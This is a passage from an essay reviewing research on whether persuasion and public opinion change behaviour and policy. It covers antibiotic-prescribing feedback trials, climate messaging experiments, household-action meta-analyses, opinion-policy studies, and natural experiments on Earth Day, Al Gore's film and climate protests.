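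Because the letter went only to heavy prescribers, it would have cut England's total by just 0.85 per cent even if all 1,581 practices had received it at the start. The government's target was 4 per cent. But the letter was cheap enough to repeat, and it became annual, according to the report of a later English trial, *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices*.

### Making doctors explain themselves

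A larger American trial followed the pilot. Its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, criticised earlier efforts for assuming that doctors prescribe badly because they don't know the guidelines. If they do know them, more education may achieve little. Meeker and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, reported the results for 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months, practices received some combination of three measures, or none:

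| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing at start | At month 18 | Extra fall compared with no measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| On-screen list of alternatives to antibiotics | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written justification, visible in the patient's record | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Emails comparing the doctor with the best performers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

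Written justification and peer comparison both reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescribing. These effects look much bigger than the 3.3 per cent in England, but Meeker and colleagues counted only prescriptions for infections that do not need antibiotics, while the English figure covers all antibiotic prescribing. The American doctors had also volunteered, and the researchers contacted them repeatedly.

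Prescribing fell by nearly half even in practices that received none of the three measures. Every clinician had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching, and either could have contributed to the fall. The trial therefore cannot show that education is useless, but it does show that doctors who had just taken the same course prescribed even less when they had to account for their prescribing.

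Later evidence supports this. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials involving children, found that measures based on accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing fairly consistently, while those based on communication had mixed effects or none. Most of the doctors presumably knew about resistance already, but the successful measures also let them know that someone had noticed their prescribing.

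### Eleven climate messages in 63 countries

Doctors' prescribing leaves a record that researchers can check. Most climate trials instead ask people what they think or intend. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, went a little further. They recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries, mostly online, and gave each of them one of eleven short exercises that experts had proposed, or a passage of literature to read as a comparison. They then measured four outcomes:

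| Outcome | What participants did | Most effective exercise | Change compared with the literary passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rated statements about climate change from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points higher |
| Policy support | Rated nine policies from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation | 2.6 points higher |
| Sharing | Said whether they would post a climate fact on social media | Provoking negative emotions | 12.1% more willing |
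| Tree planting | Screened up to eight pages of numbers, each of which paid for a real tree | None | No increase; lower for four exercises |

The gains in belief were small partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100. Belief rose more among people who were less sure to begin with. But exercises that strengthened sceptics' belief in climate change mostly failed to win their support for policies. Provoking negative emotions increased sharing the most, although it reduced policy support among people whose initial belief was low to moderate.

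The tree-planting result is hard to interpret because the exercises that reduced planting were also the longest, and people who have spent a while on a survey may want to finish it. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the eleven exercises appeared to increase planting. I would not put much weight on that, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people took, and slow readers may be more willing to work through pages of numbers anyway. The safest reading is that none of the exercises made people noticeably more willing to do a dull task for the climate.

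### What people do at home

Field trials avoid this problem by recording real behaviour, such as electricity use or car journeys. Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019) combined 83 of these trials, with about three million observations, in *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action*. They excluded financial incentives and regulations, so the results concern persuasion, feedback and small changes to how choices are presented.

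Effects are given as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect was 0.093. Providing information, the most common approach, had an effect of 0.048, and telling people how they compared with others had an effect of 0.077.

Nisa and colleagues also express the average as a 6.6 per cent "probability of benefit", which they define as the chance that a random person in the treated group does better than a random person in the comparison group. That cannot be right, since the chance would be 50 per cent if the treatment did nothing. They seem to have left out the last step of the calculation:

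> chance of doing better = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ converts a score on a bell curve into a probability. For *d* = 0.093, the chance is 52.6 per cent. A 2025 review, *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action*, repeats the mistake by presenting the 6.6 per cent as an increase in environmentally friendly behaviour. It also attributes the figure to the wrong group of trials. The same review cites a more useful synthesis of ten meta-analyses, in which sustainable behaviour rose by 2 to 7 per cent compared with control groups.

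The average effect of 0.093 may be too high. Trials with at least 500 people in each group averaged only 0.028, while those with 100 or fewer averaged 0.335, probably because small trials are more likely to be published when they find an effect. However, *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change* (van der Linden and Goldberg, 2020) reanalysed the same data with other statistical methods and found an average at least twice as large. Double 0.093 is still just below the conventional threshold for a "small" effect.

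The trials provide little evidence about lasting change. Half of them ran for a week or less. Only 15 studies checked what happened afterwards, typically six or seven weeks later. Together they showed no clear benefit, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a worthwhile one.

Stern (2020), in *A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action*, argues that persuasion was never supposed to work alone, and that it can greatly increase the impact of measures that remove practical obstacles. A leaflet about insulation might do a good deal for a family that has just been offered a grant, but nothing for one that can't afford the work. Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2020), in their *Reply to ‘A reexamination on how behavioral interventions can promote household action’*, answer that finding a measure's average effect is different from working out how to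 apply it in a particular place. Both points seem fair, but the British and German experience with unleaded petrol, which sold well once it was cheaper, suggests that combining persuasion with other measures is more relevant to policy than persuasion alone.

### Explaining the harm or explaining the remedy

Most warnings describe a danger without explaining what to do about it. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of explaining the danger and explaining policies to address it. They surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group watched a short video about the effects of climate change on their own country, such as heatwaves and flooding. Another watched a video explaining how three policies work: a ban on new petrol and diesel cars, a carbon tax that returns the money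 to the public, and a green infrastructure programme. The third group watched both videos, and the fourth watched neither.

The video about harm made people more concerned and better informed. They became more willing to sign a petition and to give part of any lottery prize they won to a reforestation charity, but their support for the three policies hardly changed. The video about policies did not lead people to do more themselves, but it increased support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico, by an average of 27 per cent relative to the group that saw no video. In the richer countries, where 37 per cent of that group backed the tax, a rise of this size would be about ten percentage points.

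The likely reason is that most people were already concerned about climate change, with roughly three-quarters or more in each country calling it an important problem. They doubted whether the policies would cut emissions and worried that poor people or they themselves would lose out. After the policy video, the share who thought poorer people would gain from the carbon tax rose from 30 to 47 per cent. Similarly, drivers in the 1980s and 1990s needed to know that unleaded petrol would not ruin their engines.

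Participants answered the survey straight after a five-minute video, and no opponent told them that the tax would hurt them, as someone would in a real campaign. The trial still gives a reason to doubt that more alarm alone produces more support for climate policy.

### Telling politicians what voters think

Public concern may also fail to affect policy because politicians don't know about it. *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, by Pereira, Giger and colleagues, reports an experiment with Oxford Net Zero, a university programme that was inviting local politicians in six countries to an online seminar about cutting emissions. The researchers randomly varied the invitations. Some of those sent to American and British politicians included figures for local support for climate action, but none sent to politicians in France, Germany, Italy or Switzerland did, because the researchers lacked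 suitable data for those countries. The programme emailed 21,932 officials, and the analysis covers the 5,298 who opened the message.

The figures did not make American officials more interested on average, which fits poorly with the theory that politicians hold back because they underestimate their voters' support. But they did make officials' interest follow local opinion more closely. For each extra five percentage points of local support for regulating carbon dioxide, the effect of seeing the figures on officials' likelihood of clicking on a link rose by ten points. The estimates imply that the figures raised interest where more than about three-quarters of residents supported regulation and lowered it elsewhere. Three-quarters is also the national average, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. British officials showed no response, perhaps because their figures covered larger areas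 than the ones they represented.

The trial also varied who sent the invitation. European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click if it came from a climate scientist instead of a fellow politician, while American Republicans were 14.7 points less likely. Neither sender made officials more likely to click on a link to an emissions pledge 19 days later. Pereira and colleagues could not find out who attended the seminar or which towns signed the pledge, so the trial does not show whether the invitations affected policy.

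### Do effects shrink as action gets costlier?

Some of these results fit the natural expectation that information changes beliefs most, support for policy less and demanding action least. None of the eleven exercises increased tree planting. A scientist's invitation drew more clicks from European politicians than a fellow politician's did, but the sender made no clear difference to clicks on the pledge. In the household trials, the effect was 0.457 on recycling but only 0.036 on car use.

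The pattern is not consistent, though. In the 63-country trial, policy support rose slightly more than belief, and willingness to share rose much more than either. These increases are hard to compare, because a 2.3-point shift in an average rating is a different kind of quantity from an increase in the number of people who say yes. The video about climate harm had a larger effect on donations and petitions, which require some money or effort, than on opinions about policy, which require neither.

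The contrast between recycling and driving may also be partly an artefact of sample size. The recycling estimates come from an average of about 120 people each and the driving estimates from more than 100,000, and small trials report larger effects on any topic. I still expect it to be harder to get people to give up a car than to sort rubbish, but the true gap is probably narrower than the difference between those two numbers.

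*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), a newer trial, compared many strategies and found some that motivated people to act, which weakens any general claim that messages cannot affect behaviour. Telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, which environmental agencies widely recommend, was another popular form of information that failed to do so.

The results seem to be explained at least as well by whether a message gives people something they lack as by how much the action demands of them. Doctors who already knew the guidelines responded to being compared with their colleagues, and people who already worried about the climate responded to an explanation of who would pay. The demands of an action probably also limit what a message can achieve, but the trials barely test where that limit lies. Nisa and colleagues found no randomised field trials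 of persuasion about air travel or renewable energy.

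## Public opinion and climate policy

The evidence on whether public opinion leads governments to act on climate change comes mainly from comparing countries and years. Governments seem to adopt somewhat more climate policies when opinion becomes more favourable, and those policies reduce emissions, but both effects look modest. Cheaper solar power and batteries are a strong rival explanation for recent progress, although early public support for subsidies helped bring their prices down. Majority support did not stop the United States from dismantling much of its climate policy in 2025 and 2026.

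### Support is wide but shallow

*Peoples' Climate Vote 2024* (Stone, 2024) reports a UN survey in which four in five people wanted their governments to act more strongly on climate change. The Nation (2025) describes a survey of 23 countries in which 71 per cent of people, and 61 per cent in the United States, supported immediate government action. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change Report 2026* (2026) found that an average of 59 per cent across 31 countries want their country to do more. The surveys asked different questions in different places, so the lower figures in the later surveys don't show that support is falling. All three found majority support for more action, yet current policies still lead to 2.8°C of warming.

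Part of the explanation is that people can say yes to a pollster without giving anything up. When Ipsos asked people what worried them, climate change came eleventh, behind crime, unemployment and inflation. *Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition* (Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley, 2023), a review of the American evidence, cites an estimate that households would pay about $80 a year to reduce emissions. That would support a carbon price of perhaps $2 to $8 a tonne, while a recent estimate puts the damage from each tonne at $185. In survey experiments, support also drops when people hear what a policy would cost them.

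National averages also hide large differences between parties. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,524 American adults in March 2026 for *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans in the survey wanted the federal government to do more. The gap has been at least 51 points in the decade that Pew has been asking the question. In a survey for the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 58 per cent of registered voters preferred a candidate who supports action on global warming and 14 per cent preferred one who opposes it. But voters in the majority can still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration.

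### Six countries and their newspapers

Public opinion may affect climate policy even where governments do less than people want, because policy might be weaker still if nobody cared. Checking whether a government adopts more climate policies after public support for them rises is a better test than comparing its policies with what people want. Schaffer, Oehl and Bernauer (2021), in *Are policymakers responsive to public demand in climate politics?*, ran this test for the United States, Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Spain from 1995 to 2010.

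They could not find surveys that had asked the same climate question in all six countries for 16 years, so they read two newspapers from each country. They recorded every claim that the country should do more about climate change, do less or leave things as they were, and calculated:

> published opinion = (claims for more action − claims for less) / all claims

For example, 60 claims for more action, 20 for less and 20 for no change give a score of 0.4. The researchers measured salience separately, as the share of all articles that dealt with climate change. They also counted new national climate policies each year, and the annual count ranged from 0 to 16.

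The models predict about one extra policy if published opinion rises by 0.2 from one year to the next. They also predict that a cabinet made up entirely of left-wing parties would adopt about four more policies a year than one with no left-wing parties. In Italy, published opinion fell suddenly in 2008 after a burst of new policies in 2007, as Wlezien's thermostat model would predict.

What people want done about climate change seems to influence policy more than how much they hear about it, but attention strengthens the effect. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that policymakers responded to opinion "rather than to the mere salience" of the issue, but in most versions of their main model, an increase in coverage also went with more policies. This link disappeared when they matched coverage of a particular subject, such as renewable energy or buildings, to policies on that subject. Even then,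 a rise in coverage made policymakers respond more strongly to a rise in favourable claims.

To guard against reverse causation, the researchers excluded statements by members of the government and comments on policies already adopted. They also tested whether the previous year's opinion predicted this year's policies. These precautions are sensible, but a bill can take more than a year to pass, and campaigners and companies are most vocal while it is being debated. Favourable claims could therefore rise before a law passes because ministers have already promised it. A new scientific assessment or an international summit could also prompt both the claims and the law.

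Newspaper claims may not measure public opinion at all. One of the favourable claims, for example, was expert advice from the US National Academies, which had told Congress that the country should cut its emissions. The researchers found that the measure tracked an American poll question on the environment reasonably well, but their results could partly reflect governments listening to the scientists and campaign groups that journalists quote.

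### Surveys in Europe

Anderson, Böhmelt and Ward (2017), in *Public opinion and environmental policy output*, avoided that problem by using surveys. They studied European democracies between 1974 and 2015, comparing how important people thought it was to fight pollution with the number of renewable energy policies their governments introduced. Because they compared each country with itself over time, lasting differences, such as Norway's rivers or Germany's strong Green party, can't explain the result. They also allowed for each country's income, energy use and number of new policies the year before.

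Governments introduced an average of 0.87 renewable energy policies a year. A one-point rise in concern, on a scale from 1 to 4, predicted about a third of an extra policy. Changes of that size are rare, and a more typical rise of just under half a point predicted about 0.15 extra policies. The paper also reports that one version of the model predicts 1.33 extra policies, but that figure appears to be a multiplier meaning 33 per cent more policies, which is close to the other estimates.

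Including opinion in the model reduced its average error only slightly, from 46.3 to 44.5 per cent. The survey question was about pollution in general, and its wording changed over the years, which may have created some of the apparent shifts in opinion. Anderson and colleagues also compared changes in opinion with policies from the same year. If a government announced a solar subsidy in March and concern rose in an autumn survey, this would count as evidence that opinion influenced policy, even though the subsidy came first.

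Concern about climate change itself shows a similar pattern across more countries. In *How Does Public Opinion Affect Climate Change Policies?*, Tai, Cao and Solt estimated this concern for 1992 to 2022 and found that, in a sample of 85 countries, greater concern was associated with more climate policy. The studies used such different measures that their agreement makes a real link more likely, though some of the same outside factors could be influencing all their results.

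### American states and Congress

American states share national news and a federal government but have different voters, so comparing them avoids some of the differences found between countries. Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018), in *The importance of salience*, distinguished between whether people in a state saw climate change as a problem and how much attention they paid to it (salience). As Schaffer and colleagues summarise the results, differences in salience between states affected how much climate policy they adopted, and salience and seeing climate change as a problem reinforced each other. Salience had a larger role here than in the six-country study.

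Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips looked beyond climate at 39 state policies on eight issues. They found that states were highly responsive to public opinion on specific policies, especially on salient issues, yet did what the majority wanted only about half the time. These findings are compatible because raising support for a law from 60 to 70 per cent may make it much more likely to pass, even if other obstacles still stop it in most states.

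Congress has a similar record. *Collective Representation in Congress* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2025) compared survey results with what happened to 103 important proposals between 2006 and 2022. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55 per cent of them, which is only slightly better than chance. Majorities supported 71 per cent of the proposals and Congress passed 49 per cent, so passing the same number at random would have matched majority opinion about half the time. Congress passed 54 per cent of the popular proposals and 38 per cent of the unpopular ones.

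Most of the failures were popular bills that died in the Senate, where a minority can block most legislation. The House passed 60 of the 69 popular bills that needed both chambers, and the Senate passed 37. The most ambitious American climate bill of that period, the Waxman-Markey bill to cap emissions, passed the House in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate.

Unlike most bills, these 103 proposals were all prominent. In *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, the sociologist Paul Burstein studied a random sample of proposals instead. He found that the public can get what it wants, but mainly on the few issues that attract its attention. *Public Opinion* (Burstein, 2014), a chapter of the same book, describes the worry that earlier research overstated the public's influence because pollsters ask about the subjects on which voters are most likely to hold politicians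 to account.

Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki suspect the opposite bias. They argue that polls on every issue would show Congress agreeing with the public more often, because Congress rarely takes up ideas that nearly everyone dislikes and leaves many popular old laws alone. They may be right, but agreement on issues that few people notice is poor evidence that the public influences Congress. Burstein's finding suggests that a large majority in favor of climate policy has much less influence when climate change ranks eleventh among people's worries.

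### From policies to emissions

In their 2020 paper *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser measured how climate laws affected emissions in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. On average, each new law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78 per cent during its first three years and by 1.79 per cent after that. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament rather than government orders, and from countries with a strong rule of law. Eskander and Fankhauser estimated that climate laws had prevented 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2016, about as much as the world emits in a year.

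These averages may hide big differences between policies. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues studied 41 countries that had introduced about 1,500 policies between 1998 and 2022. They looked for sudden drops in emissions that a comparison with other countries could not explain, then checked which policies had come into force at about that time. They found only 63 cases of large cuts, totalling 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Most involved several policies together, often including a tax or another measure that raised the price of polluting.

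The other policies may still have worked. A search for sudden drops in emissions will miss a building code that takes thirty years to affect most houses, or a subsidy whose main benefit is cheaper equipment in other countries. But the result gives less reason to hope that public support will lead directly to lower emissions, because many of the successful combinations include higher prices, which voters like least.

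In the following illustrative calculation, opinion in one country becomes more favourable once and stays there. The low case uses a typical shift in the European surveys and assumes that half the link between opinion and policy is due to other factors, such as expert advice. The high case uses a rise of 0.2 in published opinion in the six-country study and assumes opinion caused the whole effect.

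| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Extra policies predicted | 0.15 | 1 |
| Share caused by opinion (assumed) | 50% | 100% |
| Eventual cut in emissions per policy | 1.79% | 1.79% |
| Combined effect on emissions | 0.13% | 1.79% |

In a country that emits 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, this would save between 0.7 and 9 million tonnes a year. The effect could build up if published opinion stayed 0.2 higher for a decade. The six-country model would then predict eight or nine extra policies and, on the high-case estimate, these would eventually cut emissions by about 14 per cent. That would be substantial, but well short of the 45 per cent cut the world needs by 2035 to return to 1.5°C.

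The calculation treats all policies as equal, though their effects differ. Schaffer and colleagues gave an efficiency label for fridges the same weight as a fuel tax. If favourable opinion mostly produces labels and subsidies, the average effect of a climate law may overestimate what those policies achieve. It may underestimate it if a subsidy in one country makes clean energy cheaper everywhere.

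### Who made solar power cheap

Solar panels are the best example of that wider benefit. Their price fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, and people who have never worried about the climate now buy them to save money. As with unleaded petrol and roll-on deodorant, a good substitute can reduce the harm without further persuasion.

Policies to expand the market supported sales of solar panels while they were still expensive. In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated that these policies accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Larger sales paid for bigger factories and more private research. Government-funded research also helped, especially in the early years.

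Public support clearly contributed to some of these policies. In the 1990s, campaigners in Aachen, Germany, persuaded the city to have the local utility pay owners of solar panels enough to cover their costs. In 2000, a government that included the Greens passed a national law based on the same principle. Electricity customers paid for it through a charge that initially cost each household very little. Without environmentally minded voters, Germany would probably not have subsidised solar power so heavily or so early.

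Many of those voters cared more about nuclear power than about carbon dioxide. Other important contributions to cheap solar power had little to do with public concern of any kind. Japan supported solar power partly because it imported nearly all its oil. Chinese firms, backed by national and local governments that wanted export industries, built the factories that met European demand. Climate opinion contributed even less to batteries at first, because manufacturers developed lithium-ion cells for camcorders, phones and laptops before carmakers used them widely. It is reasonable to credit the public with making solar power cheap sooner, perhaps by several years, but nobody has measured how many.

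### Energy security and lobbying

Governments have also cut emissions for reasons other than public concern about the climate. After the oil crisis of 1973, France built nuclear power stations to reduce its dependence on imported oil. Its carbon dioxide emissions fell by about a fifth during the 1980s, when few voters had heard of global warming. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave European governments a similar reason to install wind and solar power faster. But pursuing energy security can also raise emissions, since a country with plenty of coal can become more self-sufficient by burning it.

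Fossil-fuel companies have opposed climate policy. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying by companies on both sides reduced the Waxman-Markey bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Lobbying by firms that expected to lose from the bill was more effective per dollar than lobbying by firms that expected to gain. According to Gazmararian and colleagues, interest groups also spend heavily to distort politicians' impressions of what the public wants.

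A 13-point effect is nearly as large as the 16-point difference between popular and unpopular proposals in Congress, although the first figure is an estimate for a single bill and the second is a simple comparison. Few comparable figures exist. *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, a post on the EA Forum, concludes that there is too little evidence to separate the effect of lobbying from what would have happened anyway. *Writing Your Representatives*, another post, cites a 2021 review in which some studies found that public opinion mattered a great deal and others found that elites and interest groups mattered far more.

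Public attention may limit what lobbyists can do. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a literature review on the same forum, gives a 65 per cent chance that lobbying works better when the public isn't paying attention, and a 70 per cent chance that a dollar spent opposing a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent supporting one. If both claims are right, opponents of climate policy have an advantage, and it is greatest on technical rules that voters never hear about.

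### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

The Inflation Reduction Act, the large American climate law of 2022, was designed to work with public opinion. Earlier proposals had tried to make pollution more expensive, whereas this law offered tax credits for electric cars, clean power and factories. Many of the new jobs went to Republican states. Gazmararian and colleagues reviewed evidence that such visible local benefits could build lasting support, but warned that opponents were already preparing to repeal the law. In one survey, 71 per cent of Americans doubted that the government would keep its promises to invest in their communities.

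The United States reversed several climate policies in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 Congress ended the tax credit for electric cars, effective that September, and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects to qualify for credits. Eighteen House Republicans had asked their leaders in 2024 not to repeal the energy credits entirely. The bill passed the House by four votes, so a few of those members could have stopped it by voting no. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars. Insurance Journal reported that by May the administration had quickly reversed both Biden-era policies and older ones.

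Majority support nationwide did little to protect these policies, probably because Republican politicians answer mainly to Republican voters, fewer than a third of whom want more federal action. The July 2025 bill also combined the cuts to climate spending with tax cuts that the party wanted much more. Republicans could undo much of the 2022 climate law without any Democratic votes because they used the same procedure Democrats had used to pass it on their own.

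Congress wrote the ozone clause into law in 1977, but the greenhouse gas finding was an EPA decision, so a later EPA could try to withdraw it.

Canada shows the more familiar danger, that voters may turn against a policy whose cost they can see. In April 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney cut the charge on carbon in petrol and heating fuel to zero, although his own party had introduced it. Most households had received more in rebates than they paid in the charge, but the rebates had done little to make it popular. Carney kept the carbon price on large industrial emitters, a charge few voters see on their bills. Australia in 2014 and Ontario in 2018 had also abandoned carbon prices after changes of government.

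Producers' interests help explain which credits survived in the United States. The 2025 law kept credits into the 2030s for nuclear power, geothermal energy and grid batteries, all of which had Republican supporters. Schaffer and colleagues had found that countries with more policies on a subject tended to adopt still more, and took this as good news for the climate. But their measure counts every policy a country has ever adopted, including those it later repealed.

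## Protests, films and extreme weather as natural experiments

Natural experiments can separate the effect of public attention from other causes better than opinion statistics can. They suggest that school strikes won votes for the German Greens, and that a day of activism in 1970 influenced some young Americans for decades. A popular film increased sales of carbon offsets for a few months. The evidence that protesters brought about Britain's net-zero law is weaker, and hardly any studies of public attention have measured its effect on emissions.

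### Rain on the first Earth Day

On 22 April 1970, between 20 and 25 million Americans, about one in ten, took part in the first Earth Day. They marched, picked up litter, planted trees and held teach-ins at schools and colleges. Differences in the weather that day offer a way to estimate what the event achieved. Comparing towns by the size of their events would be misleading, because people in towns with big events probably cared more about the environment already. But the organisers had fixed the date in advance, and unexpected rain was as likely in towns that cared about the environment as in towns that didn't. If the rainy places later differed from the dry ones, the likely reason is that Earth Day went less well in the rainy ones.

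Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, compared each area's rain on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, with its usual rain on that date. They then looked at survey answers from 1977 to 1993 on whether the country was spending too little on the environment. Among people who had been under 20 in 1970, 74 per cent said it was. An extra four millimetres of rain was associated with a fall of about three percentage points in that share. Across all ages, the link was weak and disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

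Wetter places also had slightly more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades, and more babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s. Four millimetres of rain was associated with roughly 0.1 extra cases per 100 births, compared with a normal rate of about one. An increase of around a tenth seems too large to be the effect of one day's rain a decade earlier. But births between 1969 and 1971 showed no such pattern, so the wetter counties do not seem to have been less healthy to begin with.

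The method assumes that rain on that date was unrelated to anything else that later affected the same places. This assumption is risky because rain falls on whole regions and opinion also varies by region. In simulations for *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), up to 99 per cent of standard tests found effects that did not exist. Hungerman and Moorthy checked for this problem by repeating their analysis with rain on about 500 other April days. Only about one day in a hundred produced as strong a link with young people's support for spending. For carbon monoxide, eight in a hundred produced as strong a link, so that result could more easily be chance.

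To credit turnout in particular, one must also assume that rain affected later attitudes only by keeping people at home. Researchers call this the exclusion restriction. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, found 194 ways in which studies that use weather might violate it, and showed that some are plausibly large enough to overturn published results. The Earth Day evidence on turnout is thin. It comes mainly from a survey of 1,300 young adults, of whom 48 remembered demonstrating in 1970. In most versions of the analysis, four millimetres of rain reduced that number by about 0.8 percentage points, which implies:

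> change in support ÷ change in turnout = 3 points ÷ 0.8 points ≈ 4

Each person who stayed at home would have had to account for four people's opinions, which is impossible if Earth Day influenced only those who attended. Many participants may have forgotten the day, or not thought of picking up litter as a demonstration. Rain may also have shortened events and reduced local press coverage. The result therefore makes more sense as the effect of a successful Earth Day on a community than as the effect of attendance on an individual.

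The opinion surveys of 1977 to 1993 recorded where respondents lived when they answered, but some had spent Earth Day elsewhere. Hungerman and Moorthy suggest that newcomers adopted local values or chose places that suited them.

### Al Gore's film and carbon offsets

*An Inconvenient Truth*, former US vice-president Al Gore's documentary about climate change, opened across America in June 2006. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) tested whether the film changed purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for projects such as renewable energy and tree planting to make up for the buyer's emissions. Carbonfund, a non-profit that sold offsets, had records showing the date and postcode of 12,902 purchases.

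In June and July, offset purchases within ten miles of a cinema showing the film rose by about 50 per cent compared with purchases further away. Signs of an effect were weaker in August and September and gone by October. An offset typically covered one year, so buyers who had formed a habit would have bought another in the summer of 2007. Jacobsen found little evidence of repeat purchases, though Carbonfund did not remind buyers when their year was up.

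The film's screenings were distributed less randomly than rainfall, because it tended to play in more liberal areas. But purchases near the cinemas and further away followed similar trends before the film opened and after it left, so any other explanation would have to involve something that began and ended with the film's run.

The 50 per cent increase amounted to 182 offsets, which paid for cuts of about 2,900 tons of carbon dioxide. If every other seller had the same increase, the national total would be 117,000 tons, roughly what 5,500 American households emit in a year. People would have spent an extra $646,000 on offsets, compared with about $20 million on tickets to the film in the same two months. The film may have had a larger effect through voting or other habits, but Jacobsen had no data precise enough to test this.

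### Fridays for Future in Germany

In 2019, pupils inspired by the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg skipped school on Fridays to demand climate action. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting*, studied nearly 4,000 of these protests in Germany, using mobile-phone data to estimate how many people from each county had travelled to them.

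The Greens had averaged 15.4 per cent of the vote in the previous elections. Their share grew by 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between an average county and a fairly active one. Because greener counties might produce both more protesters and more Green voters, the researchers also used rain on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike. This gave an estimate of 0.43 points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.85. A more standard calculation was too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Fabel and colleagues prefer their method because it accounts for neighbouring counties influencing each other. The Greens probably gained a little, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

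Most of the protesters were too young to vote. Where participation was higher, more people living with children said they would switch to the Greens, while other people's intentions showed no significant change. A plausible reason is that children persuaded their parents.

Members of parliament also devoted a larger share of their tweets to climate change on days with more protest in their constituencies, and Green members reacted most. In *The impact of local protests on political elite communication*, Schürmann found that local protests also drew members' attention to environmental policy, and affected parliamentary debates more than social media. In some German cities, pressure from the movement led councils to adopt more ambitious climate policies, especially councils that had done little before.

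The vote estimates come from comparing counties, so they exclude any effect the movement had equally in all of them. The Greens gained about six points in the 2021 federal election and then joined the government, but comparing counties cannot show how much of that gain was due to the protests.

### Extinction Rebellion and Britain's net-zero law

In April 2019 the campaign group Extinction Rebellion disrupted London for ten days, blocking Waterloo Bridge and other sites. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May. The next day the Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, recommended cutting net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050, and the target became law in June. ABC called the emergency declaration a "spectacular success" for the group, but noted that the declaration did not require anyone to act.

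Public concern rose. In a YouGov poll in May, 26 per cent of people named climate change among the country's top three problems, ten points more than before the protests, according to the Intergenerational Foundation. The British press also mentioned climate change more often in April than in any earlier month. But according to Quartz's *Extinction Rebellion succeeded where most climate protests fail*, the broadcaster David Attenborough also presented a BBC documentary on the subject that month, and Thunberg met British politicians. The best evidence that the protests mattered is *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Attitudes* (2024), which combined repeated surveys with an experiment on the effects of media reports and concluded that the protests probably increased concern.

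The link from concern to the law is much weaker. After a UN scientific report on 1.5°C of warming, ministers had asked the committee for its advice in October 2018, the month Extinction Rebellion launched. The Paris Agreement had already made Britain's existing target, an 80 per cent cut, look inadequate. All parties welcomed the new target, which was among Theresa May's last acts as prime minister, according to The Conversation's *Rishi Sunak's green backtracking contrasts strongly with previous prime ministers' efforts*. Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero by 2025. In process-tracing terms, the claim that the protests led to the law passes a hoop test, because ministers almost certainly knew about them, but there is no smoking gun. The protests may have helped the law pass sooner or with less argument.

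*Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) compared people in Germany interviewed just before and just after road blockades and similar actions by the group Last Generation. Support for the Greens and worry about the environment rose one or two days before the protests. The group did not usually announce its actions, so the most likely explanation is that something in the news affected both the public and the activists. Someone with only monthly polls could easily have attributed the rise to the protests.

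### Do disruptive protests backfire?

Streyczek found no significant effect from the protests themselves. But the data covered only 29 protests, and the estimate for Green support is compatible with anything from a five-point fall to a seven-point rise. In Britain, Social Change Lab commissioned three surveys around Just Stop Oil's road and oil-terminal blockades in April 2022, and found no loss of support for climate policies.

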